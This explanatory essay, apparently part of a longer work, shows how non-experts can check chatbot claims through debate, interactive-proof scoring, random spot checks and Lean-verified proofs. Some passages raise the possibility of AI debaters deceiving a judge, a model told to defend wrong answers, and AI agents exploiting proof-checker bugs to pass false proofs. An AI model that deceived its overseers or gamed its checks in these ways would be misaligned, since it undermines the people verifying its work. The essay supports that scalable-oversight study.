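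Competition rewards each debater for exposing any mistake it finds, which discourages the two systems from agreeing to deceive the judge. But it can't make a debater detect a mistake that both systems share. Elasky and colleagues found that the critics in their study erred more often by endorsing a wrong answer than by inventing an objection to a right one.

A user can partly get around this by telling the second system to argue against the first answer even if it would otherwise agree. It may then raise a weak point that it would have passed over. But it would also have argued against a correct answer, so its objection alone is not evidence that the first answer is wrong. The reasons it gives can be evidence, but only if the user can check them.

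### Making two chatbots argue

One Reddit user in the study by Owens and colleagues made chatbots argue with each other about a legal problem. People can easily do this by pasting each chatbot's answer into the other, but the result differs in important ways from the debates in these experiments.

In the experiments, each debater had to keep to its side, but chatbots often drift towards agreement when nothing requires them to disagree. Carro and colleagues had to instruct theirs to argue a consistent position, because they expected models trained to be truthful to say the same thing in different words. A user who sees two chatbots converge can't tell whether one has found the truth or has just given in. It helps to get each chatbot's answer before it sees the other's, and to hold it to that answer. The experiment with handwritten digits showed how much a dishonest debater gains when it can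 change its answer.

Carro and colleagues also controlled the rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time and to the same length, and each debate had two versions, one with the order reversed. They did this because earlier research had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. When a user pastes answers back and forth between chatbots, one of them always has the last word, and the longer answer may seem more thorough. She may not need many rounds, though. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave almost all of the benefit of a full debate, and that further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. Their judges were AI models, so people might benefit more from rebuttals, but one good objection that she can check is a sensible place to start.

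The debaters' evidence needs checking too. In the early experiments that gave debaters a text to quote, they could cite verified quotations, so the judge could rely on those. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the material debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". An ordinary chatbot can invent a quotation from the disaster authority, and the other chatbot may not look it up, so the user has to open the source herself.

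In the experiments, one of the two answers was always right, so a participant who understood nothing could still be right half the time by guessing. This condition is the hardest to reproduce outside the laboratory, where both answers can be wrong. If one chatbot defends a toll of 212, another defends 160 and the real figure is 469, the debate will still seem to have a winner, and the reader may come away more confident in a false number. She should therefore let each chatbot choose its own figure, ask both what evidence would show that neither figure is right, and be prepared to leave the question open. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gave probabilities instead of picking a winner, so they could report low confidence when a debate had only confused them.

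## Breaking a claim into checks a person can carry out

A good debate leaves the judge with one small question that she can settle herself. Someone with a single chatbot can sometimes get to such a question too, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while. If a chatbot suggests 83 and 97, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer in seconds, regardless of how the chatbot found the numbers or how often it gets arithmetic wrong.

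Other answers can't be checked with a single multiplication. If the chatbot claims that no two such numbers exist for 8,053, the obvious check is to divide 8,053 by each of the 24 prime numbers up to 89, which is about as much work as answering the question from scratch.

### How a weak verifier can test a strong prover

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier who doesn't trust the prover asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. Computer scientists have studied these proofs since the 1980s.

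Suppose a colour-blind woman has two socks that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She shows him one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and decides at random whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks whether she did. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If the socks are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is one in 1,024.

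Ten right answers would therefore be strong evidence of a difference she can't see. Strictly speaking, they would show only that he can tell the socks apart, which he might do by spotting a loose thread.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines a soundness error as accepting a false claim, including when the prover chooses its strategy to deceive, and a completeness error as rejecting an honest proof of a true claim. In the sock example, the chance of a soundness error after ten rounds is one in 1,024, and the chance of a completeness error is zero. The paper also includes six families of mathematical tasks for AI agents in which the chance of a soundness error is below one in eight million.

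The verifier has to choose her questions at random after the prover has committed to a claim, so that the prover can't test false claims against those questions in advance and submit one that passes. A forger can do this with a public detector by trying 20 fake pictures and posting the one that passes.

### How many passed checks are enough

The classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that never slips. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc adapt it to a person who makes mistakes and has limited time, with a chatbot as the prover. A review goes like this:

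1. The person fixes the claim and any records it refers to. She also chooses δ, the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate, such as 5%.
2. She picks a check, the chatbot supplies the details she needs for it, and she carries it out.
3. If the check fails, she rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, she multiplies a running score, which started at 1, by 1 ÷ q̄. Here q̄ is an upper limit on how often a false claim would pass that check.
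5. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1 ÷ δ, which is 20 if δ is 5%. If she runs out of time first, she doesn't accept it.

She can also ask the chatbot to explain something, but explanations add nothing to the score.

The limit q̄ combines two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly:

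q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The formula assumes the worst about her mistakes, namely that every check she gets wrong lets the false claim through.

The chance that she ever accepts a false claim is then at most δ, whatever the chatbot answers. In the proof, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If a false claim passes each check half the time, the score is equally likely to double or drop to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. Someone who starts such a game with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

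A true claim can also fail, because the person may slip or the chatbot may give her the wrong details. If a is the lowest chance that the chatbot answers adequately, then over n rounds

P(accepting a true claim) ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

where n is the number of passes she needs. More checks therefore protect her better against false claims but make her more likely to reject a true one.

The theorem doesn't supply any of these numbers. Anyone who applies it has to justify q and c, and also a if they want some assurance that true claims will pass. The approach is attractive mainly because q can come from the structure of the task. For example, the friend with identical socks is right half the time on any day and with any pair. Testers who calibrate a checker, by contrast, learn only how it did on old claims and have to hope that new ones are similar.

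Justifying c is much harder. An average success rate from a group of volunteers isn't enough, because the limit has to hold for this person and this check, even if the chatbot gives her accurate details in a confusing layout. The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If a chatbot submitted 20 versions of a false answer, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one got through would be 64%.

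### One wrong number in a grid

In 1977, the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a test that fits this scheme well. It checks the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers. Suppose grid A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), grid B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and a chatbot claims that A × B is grid C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

The person tosses a coin for each column and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose she gets (1, 1). She multiplies each row of B by these numbers and adds up the results, which gives (11, 15). She does the same to A with (11, 15) and gets (41, 93). If C is the product of A and B, doing the same to C with (1, 1) must also give (41, 93). It gives (41, 94), so C is wrong.

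If the coins had come up (1, 0), both routes would have given (19, 43) and she would have missed the mistake. The wrong number is in the second column, so she finds it whenever the second coin comes up heads. With several wrong numbers, the errors can cancel out when a given coin lands one way, but not both ways. So a wrong product passes at most half the time, however large the grids are.

Five correctly executed checks let a wrong product through in at most 1 in 32 reviews, or 3.1%. If she carries out each check correctly 97% of the time, q̄ is 0.515, and five passes raise the score to about 27.6, above the threshold of 20. The table assumes that the chatbot always answers adequately and that her mistakes are independent.

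| Passes required | Wrong product accepted, at most | Right product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5% | 97% |
| 3 | 13.7% | 91% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 74% |

With five checks, she is at least 23 times as likely to accept a correct product as a wrong one. If half of the chatbot's products are correct, then by Bayes' rule a product she accepts has about a 96% chance of being correct.

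She could also do the whole multiplication herself. For 20-by-20 grids this takes about 15,600 additions and multiplications, compared with 11,700 for five checks, so the checks save her little work. For 1,000-by-1,000 grids it takes about two billion, compared with 30 million. At either size she would want a spreadsheet, and would then be trusting its arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues argue that five small checks can also be more reliable than a single large one. In their example with 20-by-20 grids, a person who multiplies everything in one go accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.3% for five checks. But these figures depend on their assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, the 6.2% falls to 3.4%, and the full multiplication also accepts more of the right products. Nobody has measured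 which assumption is more accurate.

### One clash in a schedule

The paper's other example is a conference schedule that a chatbot claims has no conflicts. The organiser can split this claim into requirements, such as that Lee, one of the speakers, is never in two sessions at once. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and his panel starts at 10:15, the organiser only has to compare those times to see that the schedule is wrong.

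Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. An organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 95% chance of missing the violation. If she keeps picking at random and may repeat requirements, she needs 59 checks to get that chance below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. Even without repeats, 19 checks leave a 5% chance of missing it, so it is better to check all 20.

In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser gets each check right 90% of the time. She would need 332 random passes to accept it. They also note that checking all 100 once would be enough if she made no mistakes.

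Her own mistakes matter more in a long review. If she is right on 97% of checks and rejects the schedule at the first failure, a perfect schedule will pass all 20 checks only about 54% of the time. In practice she would sensibly repeat any failed check, but that is a different procedure, and its error rates would need to be calculated separately.

Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them:

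| Share of possible checks that a false claim fails | Random checks needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Freivalds' test puts a tiny mistake in the top row of this table. Someone who recalculated one number at random in a 20-by-20 grid would have a 1 in 400 chance of finding a single mistake. The test uses coin tosses to combine whole columns, so the same mistake shows up in half of all possible checks. A total at the bottom of a column of figures works similarly, because changing any one figure changes the total.

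The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's report with 40 references. If the chatbot invented ten of them, a reader who looks up ten at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. If it invented only one, her chance is 25%. She can therefore use a spot check to learn whether the references are generally bad, but not whether all of them are good. She also has to choose the sample herself, since a chatbot asked for "a few references to check" could offer only real ones.

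She may prefer to check the references that look suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by mixing random checks with ones that follow up on something in the conversation. Only the random checks have a known chance of exposing a false claim, so the others don't raise the score. In the conference example, if one check in five is random, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

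### An AI model in the verifier's place

Nobody has yet tested this method on people. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to 198 difficult science questions. The answers Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6% of them, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.

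Haiku did much worse on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. It accepted, without revision, 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of most of these runs, warns that a model near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and miss the flaws in bad ones.

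The AI verifier in these runs could ask any questions and had no fixed checks or scoring rule, so the results don't test the guarantee. They do suggest that having a second chatbot question the first works on questions the second can handle, but a layperson usually can't tell which questions those are.

### Judging one step at a time

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) had people judge arguments in pieces, without mathematics. In this method, which they called factored evaluation, each judge sees only one step of an argument. The experiment involved no AI models, so its age matters less than it would for a test of chatbots.

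In one study, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, supporting it with smaller claims and supporting those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the combined estimates for any step were too low, the whole claim failed. The researchers analysed 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true.

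People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Judging the steps helped somewhat. With the most favourable rule for combining estimates, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, but the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges' estimates for the same step varied widely, so the verdict depended heavily on the rule for combining them.

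One of the false claims that judges approved was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on immature adults. Other parts of the review made the characters' ages clear, but no short quotation did, so the judge of that step had little reason to object. In eight of the nine false approvals, judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

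A false claim in this experiment could therefore consist of steps that all looked fine. Freivalds' test rules this out, because a wrong matrix product fails at least half of the possible checks. Nobody knows what share of the steps would look wrong in a false argument about a film review, and it may be close to zero if a skilled arguer chose them. Ought suggested making the steps simpler and letting rebuttals include explanations as well as quotations, but had not tested whether these changes would help.

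### Proofs that a small program checks

A long mathematical proof can have millions of steps, and one bad step can ruin it. Random checks would almost certainly miss that step, so the only safe course is to check every step, which a computer can do with a program called a proof assistant. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a part called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule.

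How convincing a proof sounds doesn't affect the result from Lean's kernel, the program that checks it, so a fluent but wrong proof has no advantage. It also doesn't matter that an AI wrote the proof, or how often that AI makes mistakes. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created Lean, points out that the kernel is small, and that anyone who doubts it can export the proof and run a different checker.

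Breaking a claim into smaller checks can save a person a lot of work, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, specialists took two months to find a serious gap, and he needed another year to repair it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, so reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 150 days.

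*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, this time without a researcher directing them. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the first.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a separate project to formalise the theorem, checked the first proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. Since an AI agent could in principle exploit a bug in Lean, he also looked for signs of cheating. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, and concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely.

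This step again relied on AI, because Buzzard would not have seen a suspicious line that the agent failed to flag. But it was an extra precaution, and Lean's own check didn't depend on it. Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was right, so the formal version hardly changed his confidence in the theorem. It matters more as evidence that people can check AI-written proofs far too long for anyone to read.

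### What the layperson still takes on trust

Most people who hear that a computer has checked a proof will never run the check themselves. Buzzard used a 96-core machine, and the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A layperson is trusting him and others who say they ran it. But Anthropic has published the code, so anyone with the equipment can repeat the check and dispute their claim if it fails.

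The checker may also have bugs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes one that, in July 2026, let through a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after the report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another, outside the kernel, that made a nonsensical proof appear to have been checked. The developers have fixed that one too.

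The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat an unreviewed AI-written proof as if its author might be trying to trick them. For such proofs, it recommends a tool that runs the proof through several separately written kernels. A false proof would then pass only if it exploited a fault that all the kernels share. Separately written programs can share faults, as Knight and Leveson found with their missile programs, but a shared fault is much less likely than a fault in one kernel.

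Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't help if the formal statement doesn't mean the same thing as the plain claim. The Lean Language Reference states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. For instance, when Lean subtracts counting numbers, the answer never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formal statement that includes a subtraction can therefore be true in Lean while the sentence a reader has in mind is false. The sock test has the same problem, because the friend could pass every round due to a loose thread.

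The danger is small for Fermat's Last Theorem because the statement is short and Anthropic used a tool to confirm that it matches the one already in Mathlib, which human mathematicians maintain. A layperson still can't read the statement in Lean, so she has to trust experts, but only about a short statement instead of 13 million lines.

A proof that a program is correct covers only what the formal statement specifies. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a data-compression program that its developers had verified in Lean. Automated testing still found a memory error in the supporting software that Lean programs rely on to run, which the proof didn't cover. Such gaps in coverage are a bigger problem for claims about the world.

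### Which everyday claims have such a check

Some claims that people get from chatbots break down into checks that need no expertise:

| The chatbot claims that | A layperson can | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| a source contains a quotation | open the source and search for the words | whether the source is right and whether the context changes the meaning |
| some figures add up to a total | add them | whether the figures are right |
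| a piece of code works | run it on cases whose answers she knows | the cases she didn't try |
| a schedule has no conflicts | go through every requirement | requirements missing from her list |

Testing code is the least reliable of these checks. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that works out the day of the week for any date, but it fails on 29 February. The program is right for 1,460 of every 1,461 dates, so a user who tries random dates will almost never find the fault. Someone who knows that leap years cause trouble would try that date first, but laypeople lack this sort of knowledge.

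A medical diagnosis doesn't break down in this way. Many illnesses share symptoms, so a patient who checks a wrong diagnosis against her symptoms one by one may find that it fits them all. A blood test can be a real check, but someone else has to run it and know how often it is wrong.

Causal claims are difficult to check for a different reason. If a chatbot claims that a new road made the flood in Nepal worse, checking the claim requires knowing how bad the flood would have been without the road, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate this from models and from similar valleys, but judging those estimates takes expertise.

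A forecast is easy to check once the outcome is known, but that is too late for someone who has to decide now. Even then, one result is weak evidence, because a dry day doesn't refute a 70% chance of rain. A person checking the model would need a long record of its forecasts on the same kind of question.

In contested history, people can agree on every document and still disagree about which of several causes mattered most, and they can't settle that by looking something up. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments because their method requires a claim that is definitely true or false.

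Most of these claims still contain parts that a layperson can check. For example, if a chatbot suggests a diagnosis and cites a medical guideline, she can check whether the guideline exists and contains the cited passage. She has good reason to distrust the answer if either is missing, but finding both tells her little about whether she has the illness.

The toll of 212 is in between. It is either true or false, and the reader can look for the number in the disaster authority's bulletin, compare the dates and add up the district figures. But a false toll would pass all three checks if the authority had missed some of the dead. Nobody can say how often that happens on the second day of a flood, so she has no value of q and can't turn her three passes into a probability. A failed check would be more informative. If the bulletin gave 160 for the same day, she would know that the chatbot's figure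 isn't the authority's.
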